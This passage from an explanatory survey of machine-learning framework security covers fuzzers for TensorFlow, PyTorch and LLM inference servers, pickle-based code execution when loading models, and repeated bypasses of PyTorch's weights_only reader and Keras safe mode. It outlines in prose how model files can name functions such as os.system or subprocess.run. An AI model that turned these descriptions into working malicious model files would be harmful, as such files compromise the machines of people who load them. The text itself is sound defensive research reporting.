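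A missing check can also be far from the code that needs it. In another TensorFlow flaw, the program read the second dimension of one tensor and the third dimension of another. Developers had written in comments beside those lines that it "assumes" the tensors have that many dimensions, but no code enforced this. To find the flaw, an analyser would have to follow each tensor from the caller to the line that reads it and detect that nothing had checked how many dimensions it had. Flawfinder and RATS don't follow values. Infer tracks the possible ranges of indexes and buffer sizes, but it missed a case where two tensors had different lengths and the program used the length of the first for both.

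### IvySyn starts at the kernel

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) avoids much of the guessing about arguments by working upwards from the C++ code. Python functions generally don't enforce the types of their arguments, but the C++ kernels beneath them must declare theirs. The fuzzer uses those declarations in six steps.

1. IvySyn collects the kernels from the source code. TensorFlow's kernels all build on one common class, and PyTorch lists its kernels and their argument types in a single file.
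2. It renames each kernel and puts a wrapper in its place.
3. It runs the Python tests that the framework's developers wrote. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper starts fuzzing, with the framework already in a suitable state for the call.
4. The wrapper calls the kernel repeatedly with values from a pool for each type. The pool for tensors includes very large and very negative numbers, empty shapes and tensors with up to 15 dimensions. The researchers chose these after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and a set of PyTorch bug reports.
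5. IvySyn logs a number for each combination it tries, so after a crash the last number in the log identifies the input.
6. It converts that input into Python values, looks up which Python function leads to the kernel, and writes a short program that repeats the crash.

Developers need that program because they can't tell from a crash inside C++ code whether any user of the framework could cause it. IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels, found crashes in 184, and wrote working Python programs for 135 of those. Most of the other crashing kernels couldn't be reached directly from Python. As a result, developers fixed 61 previously unknown security flaws, 39 of which received CVEs. Christou (2023), in an article also titled *IvySyn*, called the number surprisingly large because Google tests TensorFlow continuously.

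Christou and colleagues also compared IvySyn with Atheris, a Google fuzzer that favours inputs reaching new parts of the code. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes and Atheris found 35. Atheris's median rose to 59 when the researchers gave it IvySyn's type information, so that information accounted for most of the difference.

Some of the crashes are more dangerous than others. Of the 55 segmentation faults the researchers analysed, 28 came from null pointers, which usually let an attacker do no more than crash a server. The other 27 read or wrote memory in ways an attacker might be able to exploit, although the researchers did not build such attacks.

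IvySyn left about half of the two frameworks' kernels untested, though some of those were duplicates. It skipped 80 TensorFlow kernels that share data between calls, and the developers' tests never reached another 281 kernels across the two frameworks. It also doesn't change settings that TensorFlow fixes when it creates an operator, and it fills each tensor with a single repeated value. For these reasons it missed 11 crashes that another fuzzer, DocTer, found using rules about valid arguments. IvySyn also can't detect bugs that change an answer without causing a crash.

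### Rules from old flaws, and better inputs

Past flaws are a good guide to which input requirements a fuzzer should violate. *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries* describes Orion, a fuzzer whose rules for changing inputs are based on the causes of 376 earlier vulnerabilities, 278 in TensorFlow and 98 in PyTorch. One rule removes a dimension from one tensor and adds a dimension to another, to test whether the kernel checks that their shapes agree. That kind of mismatch accounted for 85 of the 376 vulnerabilities. Other rules insert zeros, NaN, empty lists or extreme numbers.

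Orion also tests developer functions, the internal Python functions that the rest of a framework relies on. These have little documentation, so fuzzers that extract argument rules from documentation can't test them. Orion finds these functions by scanning TensorFlow's source code, then runs TensorFlow's internal tests and records the arguments they use. This let it cover 2,824 developer functions as well as 1,213 public ones.

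Shiri Harzevili and colleagues reported 135 vulnerabilities found with Orion. Developers had confirmed 76 when the paper appeared, of which 69 were new and seven already had fixes. Of the 135 reports, 47 were in TensorFlow's developer functions, and 28 of those were confirmed but none had been fixed. The researchers argue that an attacker could reach such functions through public ones. That is plausible, but it depends on what the public function checks before calling the developer function, so a crash in a developer function is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a crash in a public one.

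Rules based on old flaws are less likely to find new kinds. In PyTorch 1.8.0, Orion detected 34 bugs, while DeepRel, which reuses inputs from one function to test related functions, detected 75. Orion's findings also overlapped little with those of two fuzzers that use language models to write test programs. This is partly because those fuzzers look more for logical errors, but it also suggests that each tool misses many bugs.

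More recent fuzzers do more to produce valid inputs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) uses libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer that produces strings of bytes. Each framework function needs a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into arguments, and writing thousands of these by hand is impractical. The paper's tool, FlashFuzz, uses a language model to write them, and it produced 1,151 for PyTorch and 662 for TensorFlow.

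In one of their examples, the first byte is 19. The harness divides it by 12, the number of types it supports, and the remainder of 7 selects 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte is 10, and dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the tensor gets two dimensions. Later bytes set the lengths to 3 and 4 and supply the 12 values. Any bytes therefore produce some tensor, although the function may still reject it. If the fuzzer changes the second byte to 11, the tensor gets a third dimension, and bytes that used to supply values now set its length.

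FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, of which developers had fixed eight. One bug crashed PyTorch's remainder function on a specific large negative number. Deng and colleagues had warned that measuring how much code a fuzzer reaches doesn't help with bugs like this, because the crashing value can follow the same path through the code as harmless ones. The harness in the PyTorch example also limits each dimension to a length of about 16, so it could not have produced the 40,000-row input that exposed the overflow described earlier. Time also limits fuzzing. Qin and colleagues gave each function eight hours, and at that rate a single machine would need 604 days to test 1,813 functions.

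*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes Centaur, which uses a language model to help learn the rules for each function's arguments and a solver to find values that satisfy them. Of the inputs it generated, 98.2% were valid for PyTorch and 99.24% for TensorFlow, at least 28 percentage points more than with the tools it was compared against. It found 26 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 18 and fixed one. Even when nearly every input is valid, a fuzzer still has to choose values that trigger a bug and recognise failures that don't cause a crash.

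### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Testing tools have no general way to recognise a wrong answer, so one approach is to run the same calculation in two places and compare the results. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of CRADLE, an older tool that runs a trained model on a CPU and on a GPU. The comparison can't reveal an error in code that both runs share.

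Deng and colleagues compared different frameworks instead. Programs that convert models between frameworks contain rules for replacing one framework's functions with another's. Their tool, TensorScope, uses those rules to find matching functions, combines information about valid arguments from each framework's code and documentation, and corrects its inputs when a framework returns an error message. It then runs the same calculation in both frameworks.

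TensorScope tested 1,658 functions from six frameworks and found 257 bugs, 230 of them new. Of these, 177 caused crashes, and the other 80 were mostly losses of precision and mishandled special values. Developers acknowledged all 257, but only eight CVEs resulted. The researchers also showed that faulty conversion could reduce the accuracy of three real models by 2.3% to 3.5%. TensorScope can't test a function that has no counterpart in another framework, and it can't detect an error that both frameworks make.

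A difference between two answers is not always a bug. Deng and colleagues point out that one device may calculate *a* × *b* / *N* and another *a* / *N* × *b*. These are mathematically equal, but they can give different results in 16-bit floating point, where the largest finite number is 65,504. If all three values are 300, the first calculation reaches 90,000 and overflows to infinity, while the second gives 300. More often, the results differ only in the last few digits.

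Fuzzers therefore ignore differences below a threshold. A low threshold produces many reports about harmless rounding, while a high one hides real bugs. When Li, Lu and colleagues ran NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole models, it reported an average of 296 bugs in four hours, of which 293 were inconsistent results, mostly due to numerical precision. Someone has to sort through such reports, which takes time. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues spent about 24 hours comparing CPU and GPU results for only the 135 cases they reported with Orion.

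Model compilers are easier to check because testers can compare a compiled model's output with the uncompiled model's. After studying silent bugs in `torch.compile`, Li and colleagues built a test tool, AlignGuard, which found 23 new bugs that made compiled models give wrong results. PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) presents Reprise, which found 25 bugs in the compilers PyTorch, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Fifteen were crashes during compilation, which a fuzzer can detect without knowing the correct output, and ten were wrong results. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 19 of the 25.

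One of its examples shows why it can be hard to decide whether a result is wrong. A program calculates softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, then adds the probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. In theory the sum is exactly 1, so the compiler replaces it with 1. In practice rounding errors can make the sum slightly less than 1, and then the original program returns 0 while the compiled one returns 1. The compiled program's answer is closer to the mathematical result, but this is still a compiler bug because compilation changed what the program does.

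### Memory errors on the GPU

Memory errors are easier to define than wrong answers, but on a GPU they can be just as hard to notice. Frameworks commonly reserve GPU memory in large blocks and divide it among tensors, so a write past the end of one tensor may land in another without causing a fault. AddressSanitizer, the usual tool for detecting memory errors in C++ programs, doesn't cover code running on the GPU, so Christou and colleagues could not use it to analyse four of the PyTorch crashes that IvySyn found.

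GPU-Fuzz, built by Li, Lu and colleagues, runs every test under NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which checks GPU memory. A solver generates arguments that satisfy each operator's rules, and the tool excludes values it has already used so that the solver tries new ones. It found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those caused no error visible to a Python user.

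In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 26 memory errors, and NNSmith reported none. NNSmith varies the structure of models, while these errors depend on the arguments of a single operator. But GPU-Fuzz can't detect incorrect numerical results, so it found none of the inconsistencies that NNSmith found.

It also covers only 13 of the hundreds of operators in a framework, and two researchers spent about a month writing the 45 rules for them. A language model might write rules faster, as with FlashFuzz's harnesses, but a mistake in a rule could stop the fuzzer from trying the inputs that trigger bugs.

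### Testing a server that is answering many people

Inference servers are also hard to test because a bug may depend on several requests arriving at particular moments. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that more than 35% of the bugs it studied had symptoms other than a crash. Tests that send one request at a time and check only for crashes will miss many of these bugs.

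*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that changes the timing of requests as well as their content. Its input is a schedule of events, such as sending a request, cancelling one or disconnecting. GRIEF changes when events happen, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different schedules. It checks for delays, corrupted answers and suspicious use of the server's cache.

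The researchers tested vLLM and a similar server, SGLang, for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown adds up to 13. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVEs.

- In seven cases, data belonging to one request could affect another, or the server failed to keep its stored state separate. One bug involved the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Another user's request could make the model give a fluent but wrong answer. Changing the text of the interfering request did not change the wrong answer, so an attacker could disturb the output but apparently not choose it.
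- Four cases slowed other users down. In one vLLM test, a single client sent valid requests one at a time. The median wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, and in 47 minutes only 16 of the other users' requests got any answer at all. The server reported no error.
- Two cases stopped the server or left it unable to make progress. GRIEF crashed SGLang after about two minutes with a schedule of 53 events, each of which the server accepted on its own.

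Wrong answers from a language model are especially hard to confirm because the model can give different answers to the same question. GRIEF replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions, finds the first word or word fragment that differs, and compares the probabilities the model assigned to the two alternatives during the replay. Suppose the original answer had "71" and the replay has "17", with probabilities of 40% and 41%. Rounding could easily flip such a close choice, so GRIEF dismisses the difference. If "71" had a probability of only 0.1%, GRIEF would treat the difference as a sign of a real fault. This rule reduces false alarms, but it also dismisses real faults that affect close choices.

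Each test is slow because it has to run the model. The steered fuzzer that hid a face from OpenCV needed 10.1 million altered images. Sending that many requests to a model server at one per second would take 117 days, and a server that crashes has to reload its weights before testing can continue. Zhao and colleagues reduced the computation by searching with a model of only half a billion weights, then switched to one of eight billion to measure how the cache bug affected answers to mathematics problems. A small model exercises much of the same scheduling and caching code as a large one, but their tests ran on a single GPU, so they could not reach the code that divides a large model among several GPUs.

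## Why can loading a trained model run someone else's code?

Many model files contain a small program that runs when someone opens the file. PyTorch saves models with pickle, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Some of these instructions call functions, and whoever makes the file chooses which ones. An attacker can therefore run code on another person's machine without any bug like those in the previous sections. Some newer formats can't call functions, but the programs that read them can still have bugs, and the model still needs code from somewhere.

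### A pickle, one instruction at a time

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a very simple virtual machine. The machine's instructions add and remove objects at the top of a stack, and it keeps objects for reuse in a numbered list called the memo. It runs each instruction once, in order, without loops, conditions or arithmetic. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack.

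Suppose a program saves a dictionary with one entry, which records that a model has three layers. The dictionary is an `OrderedDict`, a class from Python's standard library that PyTorch also uses to store weights by name. In the version of pickle that PyTorch uses by default, and without the instructions that fill the memo, the file contains these eight steps:

| Step | Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
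|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PROTO 2 | Notes the version of the format | Empty |
| 2 | GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Imports the module `collections` and fetches `OrderedDict` from it | the class `OrderedDict` |
| 3 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class `OrderedDict`, |
| 4 | REDUCE | Removes the arguments, calls `OrderedDict` with them and puts the result in its place | {} |
| 5 | BINUNICODE "layers" | Adds the text | {}, "layers" |
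| 6 | BININT1 3 | Adds the number | {}, "layers", 3 |
| 7 | SETITEM | Removes the top two items and stores 3 under "layers" | {"layers": 3} |
| 8 | STOP | Returns the dictionary | Empty |

Steps 2 to 4 are the dangerous ones because GLOBAL accepts any name and REDUCE calls whatever GLOBAL fetched. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `os.system`, a standard Python function that runs an operating system command. If step 2 named that function and step 3 supplied a command, step 4 would run the command.

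The attacker doesn't have to put any code of their own in the file. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the format stores a function only as its name and its module's name, so the function must already exist on the machine that loads the file. This requirement offers little protection, because every Python installation includes functions that run commands or evaluate text as code.

Checking that the result is a proper model doesn't help either, because the attacker's function runs while Python is still reading the file, before the program has a result to check.

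### Why frameworks use it and why a patch can't fix it

Pickle can save almost any Python object because it lets each class supply its own instructions for rebuilding its objects. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a tensor class has a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. When a program saves the tensor, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to a file. When another program loads the file, Python calls the function, which reads the weights from a second file and returns a tensor. An attacker can use the same feature by putting a different function's name in the file.

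Pickle also records when two objects share memory. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* gives the example of a tensor with the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor that refers to the even numbers in the first. Doubling the second tensor still changes the first after both have been saved and reloaded. JSON, a common text format for structured data, can't express this sharing. Because the meaning of a pickle instruction never changes, researchers can also open files from many years ago.

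Removing function calls from pickle would make it useless for custom objects. Pickle also can't distinguish a legitimate call from a hostile one when it loads a file, since both consist of a name and some arguments. Python's developers stopped trying to make loading safe in version 2.3, released in 2003. They removed some checks on whether a class was marked as safe to load, explaining in comments that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety and that no use of pickle justified the effort. In the current documentation, they warn users never to load a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source. PyTorch appeared more than ten years after version 2.3, and people then began to exchange pickles with strangers on a large scale.

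Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has saved models as a ZIP archive in which the numbers sit in separate files as raw bytes. A pickle file called `data.pkl` describes how to assemble them into tensors. The raw bytes can't call any functions, so the danger comes from `data.pkl`, which is usually a small part of the archive.

### Which formats store code, and which store a whole model

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish formats in two ways. The first is by how a file represents the model. A code-based format, such as pickle, stores Python objects directly. A data-based format describes the model, for example as a list of layers in JSON, and the library builds the objects from that description.

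The second distinction is how much the file holds. A self-contained file lets the user restore the whole model with one loading command. A weights-only file holds just the numbers, so the user has to build the model from separate code before loading them into it. The leaf app's company could load a self-contained file directly, but with a weights-only file it would also need the code that defines the layers.

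The table applies both distinctions to eight common cases. The last column assumes that the loading software has no bugs.

| Format | Representation | Contents | What a hostile file can do by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch `.pth` | Code (pickle), with the numbers as raw bytes | Whole model or weights | Call any function, unless the restricted reader is on |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data (a graph of operations) | Whole model | Use powerful TensorFlow operations, up to running code |
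| Keras `.keras` | Data (JSON), sometimes with Python code inside | Whole model | Run the included code if safe mode is off |
| scikit-learn's traditional format | Code (pickle or a close relative) | Whole model | Call any function |
| XGBoost JSON | Data | Whole model, without some training settings | Nothing beyond describing a model |
| ONNX | Data (a graph of predefined operations) | Whole model, mainly for inference | Very little, unless the user adds outside operations |
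| safetensors | Data | Weights | Nothing beyond supplying numbers |
| GGUF | Data | Weights and settings, for a program that already has the model's code | Nothing beyond supplying numbers and settings |

A single framework can appear in several categories. Keras can save weights without the model, and scikit-learn users can convert many models to ONNX. XGBoost's JSON files contain no executable code, but they leave out the training settings. Machines need those settings as well as the model for distributed training, so XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for that use.

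PyTorch recommends saving only a dictionary of weights, and most people who save models probably do. But that dictionary is still stored as a pickle, and the format doesn't stop an attacker from adding a function call to a file that supposedly holds only weights. The program that loads the file has to block the call.

### PyTorch's restricted reader

PyTorch 1.13 introduced a setting called `weights_only`, which replaces Python's pickle reader with a much stricter one without changing the file. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

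An older copy of PyTorch's source code shows how the restricted reader handles the eight-step example. At GLOBAL, it looks up `collections.OrderedDict` on an allowlist instead of importing it. The list also contains tensor types and the functions that rebuild tensors. `OrderedDict` is on the list, so loading continues. If the file named `os.system` instead, PyTorch would stop with an error before any call happened. At REDUCE, the reader checks again that the function is on the list. Users can add names to the list, but this version still refuses anything from the modules `os` and `sys`.

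According to the documentation, a hostile file can still crash the program or exhaust its memory. PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption during loading, but they don't promise that it can't happen. A file can also load successfully and cause trouble later. For example, a program that uses a loaded tensor as a list of positions might read or write out of bounds.

These warnings did not prepare users for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that allowed arbitrary code execution even with the setting on. PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so careful users had turned it on to load files they didn't trust. The flaw affected every PyTorch version before 2.6.0. The *PyTorch* (2025) entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives it a CVSS score of 9.3. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025) advisory credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba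 Cloud.

Zhou and Song (2025) explain in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript, another PyTorch format, even with `weights_only` on. TorchScript stores a model as a program in a subset of Python, so that it can run without Python itself. PyTorch passed TorchScript archives to a separate loader, so the restricted pickle reader never examined them. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in TorchScript and used them to run code. The flaw was in how PyTorch chose which reader to use, not in the allowlist, so a review of only the restricted pickle reader would have missed it.

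In January 2026 a second serious flaw became public, this time in the restricted reader itself. MITRE (2026), which runs the CVE database, lists it as CVE-2026-24747 and says a crafted file could corrupt memory and might lead to code execution. The OSV entry again credits Zhou and describes two missing checks.

One missing check concerned SETITEM, the instruction that stored the number of layers in step 7. SETITEM should only act on dictionaries, but the older source code doesn't check that it does, although it checks that a similar instruction, APPEND, acts on a list. The other missing check let a file declare more values than it contained, so code that trusts the declared number can read or write out of bounds. PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10.0. An assessment attached to the CVE record on 30 January 2026 listed no known exploitation.

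The restricted reader blocks the easy attack, in which a file names a dangerous function, so an attacker now needs a bug to exploit. That is a large improvement, but two such bugs became public within a year, both found by the same researcher.

The setting also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories whose models were available only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside the default allowlist. People downloaded from those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Only 36 different functions and classes were missing from the allowlist, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

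When PyTorch rejects a file, its error message lists two options, both meant only for files from trusted sources: adding the missing name to the allowlist or turning off the restricted reader. Library developers can also make this choice for their users. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a text-processing library whose loading function turns off the restricted reader because flair's own models need functions that are not on the allowlist. One of those models had over a million downloads. People who load it through flair may never see the PyTorch setting.

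### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format that stores weights and no executable code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values.

For example, a tensor called "bias" might hold four 32-bit numbers at byte positions 0 to 16. Each number takes four bytes, so the tensor needs 16 bytes, which the reader can check against the range given in the header. If the header listed 1,000 numbers for the same range, the reader would reject the file. The header cannot name a function, so the format needs no allowlist.

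Kellas and colleagues regard safetensors as secure, citing independent audits. In the best-known audit, published in 2023, the security company Trail of Bits found no flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. It did find imprecise parts of the format's specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. A scanner might treat such a file as harmless safetensors while another program loads it as something else. The developers fixed these problems. The audit covered only the code as it stood at the time, not later versions or other programs that read safetensors files.

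The format also doesn't include the code that uses the tensors to turn a leaf photograph into a diagnosis. For common designs, the app company can use code that is already in a library such as Transformers. For a new design, it may have to download Python files from the same person who uploaded the weights, and a setting called `trust_remote_code` lets Transformers run them. Digregorio and colleagues object that weights-only formats in general shift the need for trust to the model's code. That shift still helps many users, because one reviewed library can supply the code for thousands of models, while each pickle is a new program.

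### GGUF and the bugs in its readers

GGUF, released in August 2023, is a file format for loading models quickly, especially large language models. Besides the weights, it stores the vocabulary and settings such as the number of layers. The developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, designed the format for it. Because llama.cpp already contains the code for many model designs, it can run a model from a single GGUF file, which doesn't need to contain Python.

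A file format that contains no code still needs a parser, and llama.cpp's is written in C and C++, so it can have the same memory errors as an operator kernel. A GGUF file begins with a few counts, including the number of settings that follow. The program multiplies this number by the size of one setting to calculate how much memory to reserve. If the number is huge, the multiplication can overflow, as with the oversized grid described earlier. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

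In 2024 Cisco's security team, Talos, reported a flaw of this kind in the handling of that count (CVE-2024-23605) and warned that a crafted file could lead to code execution. The developers could fix the GGUF parser without changing the format, by checking the count before multiplying. Pickle's problem is in the format itself, because even a correct pickle reader calls functions.

Another flaw from the same year came from how a library handled templates, not from a memory error. GGUF files for chat models can include a template, which is text with placeholders that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The library llama-cpp-python, which makes llama.cpp available to Python programs, passed this text to a general-purpose template engine without restricting what a template could do. A hostile template could therefore run Python code (CVE-2024-34359).

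### Does a format's range explain its danger?

Digregorio and colleagues argue that the more operations a format lets a file trigger in the program that loads it, the more an attacker can do with that file, whether it contains pickle instructions or JSON. Kellas and colleagues argue much the same.

Keras's `.keras` files are mostly JSON, but the JSON can name Python classes and functions for the library to load. So can the JSON in Skops, an alternative format for scikit-learn models. Both libraries therefore need rules for which names to accept, as PyTorch's restricted reader does. XGBoost also uses JSON, but its files don't need to name functions because all its models share a basic structure that the library already contains.

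ONNX is a better test because it is so similar to TensorFlow's SavedModel. Both store a model as a graph of operations, with arrows showing which results feed into which, and both encode it in a general-purpose format called protocol buffers. They differ in the operations a graph may contain. ONNX has a limited set of predefined operations, mostly arithmetic. TensorFlow has many more, and Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues showing that some of them can give a model access to files and the network. TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted SavedModels, while scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the most secure way to store a model. Because the two formats are otherwise so similar, the choice of operations is a convincing explanation for the difference.

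The tradeoff for ONNX's safety is fewer features. Many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent. Models that can be converted lose their original Python classes, and scikit-learn recommends the format only for inference. Users can add operations from outside libraries, but then they must trust those libraries too.

Even ONNX's limited format allowed something its designers did not intend. An ONNX file can keep large tensors in separate files and give their locations. Before version 1.13.0, the ONNX library accepted locations outside the model's own folder, so a hostile model could make it read an unrelated file on the machine (CVE-2022-25882). Researchers later found a way around the fix (CVE-2024-27318). Reading a file is much less serious than running a command, and the attacker would still need a way to get the contents back, but the flaw shows that a feature as small as the ability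 to name a file can create a security risk.

The range of things a format can express determines what an attacker can do when every program works as designed, but it matters less when a program has a bug. The count of settings in a GGUF file is only a number, yet a mistake in parsing it could lead to code execution. A simpler format still helps, because it usually needs a smaller parser, which is easier to check. The safest arrangement is therefore probably a simple format with a reader written in a memory-safe language. Safetensors comes close, since its main library is written in Rust, which checks memory access.

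Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, and Kellas and colleagues know of no real-world attacks through ONNX or SavedModel. Pickle is the most expressive format, but it is also very common and an obvious place for researchers to look, so we can't tell from these findings how much its expressiveness alone matters.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues surveyed file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. They included repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified formats by file extension. There were 2,296 such repositories at the start and 16,661 in March 2025. In the last measurement, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file.

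Repositories with pickles had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Of these, 1.7 billion went to repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors, since the old pickle often stays after conversion so that older programs can still load it. Many users of these repositories probably loaded the safetensors version, so the total is a better measure of how many people could load a pickle than of how many did.

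Repositories that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month. These 4,553 repositories were 27% of the 16,661, although the paper also gives the share of pickle-only models as 21%. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and over 500 came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. A user who wants to avoid pickle for these models has to find someone else's conversion or make one, and making one normally means loading the pickle first.

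## Do the "safe" loading settings work?

Safe loading settings stop the simplest attacks, in which a model file contains its own code or names a dangerous function, but none has stopped every attack. PyTorch's `weights_only` failed twice within a year. Researchers have also found ways past similar protections in Keras, Skops and two Hugging Face libraries. In most of these cases, the library had a check but didn't apply it to the code that finally ran.

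### Keras safe mode

A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which wraps Python code written by the model's author, such as a formula for rescaling pixel values. The saved file contains that code in compiled form. Keras versions before 2.13 ran it without restriction when loading the file (CVE-2024-3660). Version 2.13 added `safe_mode`, a setting that blocks such embedded code and is on by default.

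A JSON file called `config.json` describes the model's structure, giving a module and a name for each layer. For an ordinary layer, the module might be `keras.layers` and the name `Dense`. Keras imports the module, fetches whatever has that name and uses it to build the layer.

Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras hardly checked these names. A hostile file could present `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts other programs, as a layer. Once Keras had resolved the name to a function, it made no further checks. The attacker put the command in the part of the file that describes how data flows between layers, and Keras passed it to the function while assembling the model. The attack works like the one on pickle, but uses JSON. Safe mode did not block it because the file contained no Python code, only the name of a function already on the machine.

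This flaw, CVE-2025-1550, was the first in safe mode to receive a CVE, but safe mode had an earlier weakness: a rarely used kind of weights file could run pickle code. Someone reported this in February 2024 to Huntr, a site that pays for such reports, and Huntr appears to have rejected the report. Keras's developers fixed the problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE.

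Keras 3.9 fixed CVE-2025-1550 with an allowlist. It checked the first part of each module name and accepted only the packages `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` and `keras_nlp`, so it rejected a file that named `subprocess`. In their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-48G7-3X6R-XFHP* (2025), the maintainers also told people who could not upgrade to load only models from trusted sources.

But the allowlist covered whole packages, and `keras` contains much more than layers. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog, a software security company, noticed that `keras.utils.get_file` downloads a file from the internet and saves it in a folder the caller chooses. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function instead of containing code, so a malicious model could make Keras call `get_file` with the attacker's address and folder. His report, which OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) reproduces, gives the example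 of saving a new list of accepted keys for SSH, a remote-login program, so that the attacker could log in to the machine. Neither safe mode nor the allowlist stopped this (CVE-2025-8747).

Digregorio and colleagues independently found the same route and extended it. The Keras function that turns safe mode off is also in an approved package. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes how a model's configuration could call that function during loading, even when the user had explicitly asked for safe mode. Keras then accepted embedded Python code that safe mode would have refused.

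Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. According to GitLab's advisory database, Keras now applies safe mode before it reads anything the file's author controls, and the file can no longer turn it off. Keras also checks that every object named in a file is of a type it can save as part of a model, and it blocks several of its own utilities by name. The type check is the stronger measure because it rejects a download function from any package, while the blocklist covers only utilities that somebody has already thought of misusing. Polkovnichenko had also suggested an option to refuse all Lambda layers, which would suit a company that never uses them.

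The next flaw, CVE-2025-9905, took no ingenuity to exploit. Keras still reads an older format, whose files end in `.h5`, with separate code. When a user loaded one of these files with `safe_mode=True`, Keras didn't pass the setting on to that code, so a command inside an ordinary Lambda layer still ran.

Keras's documentation stated that the setting applied only to the newer format, but the program gave no error or warning when it ignored the setting. In his report, which OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reproduces, the finder describes asking several colleagues, all security researchers and regular finalists in hacking contests, what they would expect to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting silently, even after reading the documentation. This was an informal test on a handful of people, but if they misread the setting, users without security training probably will too.

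### Is safe mode a security boundary?

A security boundary is a separation that a program's maintainers promise to defend, so any way across it counts as a vulnerability. Digregorio and colleagues reported the `.h5` flaw to Google's open-source security team, which handles such reports for Google-related projects. The team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. The previous report had changed the team's view of how reliable the setting was. In another exchange, the team argued that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python, because loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code.

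If nobody has promised to defend a setting, users may get neither a fix nor a warning when someone bypasses it. But Google's team also said that it did not speak for the Keras team, which might disagree. Keras's maintainers did disagree. They accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by passing the setting on to the old reader, along with the restrictions they had added in 3.11.0. The finder had asked only for an error message when someone combined safe mode with an old file. Google issued the CVE, although its own security team had declined to treat the problem as a security flaw.

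Later flaws support Google's doubts about reliability:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) concerns `StringLookup`, a layer that turns words into numbers using a vocabulary. The vocabulary can be a path to a file, so a hostile model could make Keras read a file on the user's machine or send a request to another server.
- Corgea's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability* describes a layer in Keras 3.13.0 that wraps a TensorFlow SavedModel. Keras loaded whichever SavedModel the file pointed to, and the attacker's code ran when the user ran the model (CVE-2026-1462).
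- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports a mistake about an empty value. Safe mode can be on, off or not yet set. The check in the Lambda layer treated "not set" as "off" and let embedded code through. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all 3.x versions before 3.15.0 as affected.

The last of these arises when a program rebuilds or copies layers outside the normal loading function, so it doesn't affect everyone who loads a model. But a company that had installed every fix up to version 3.11.3 would have patched four CVEs in safe mode, and at least three more followed.

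### Skops and the name that nobody used

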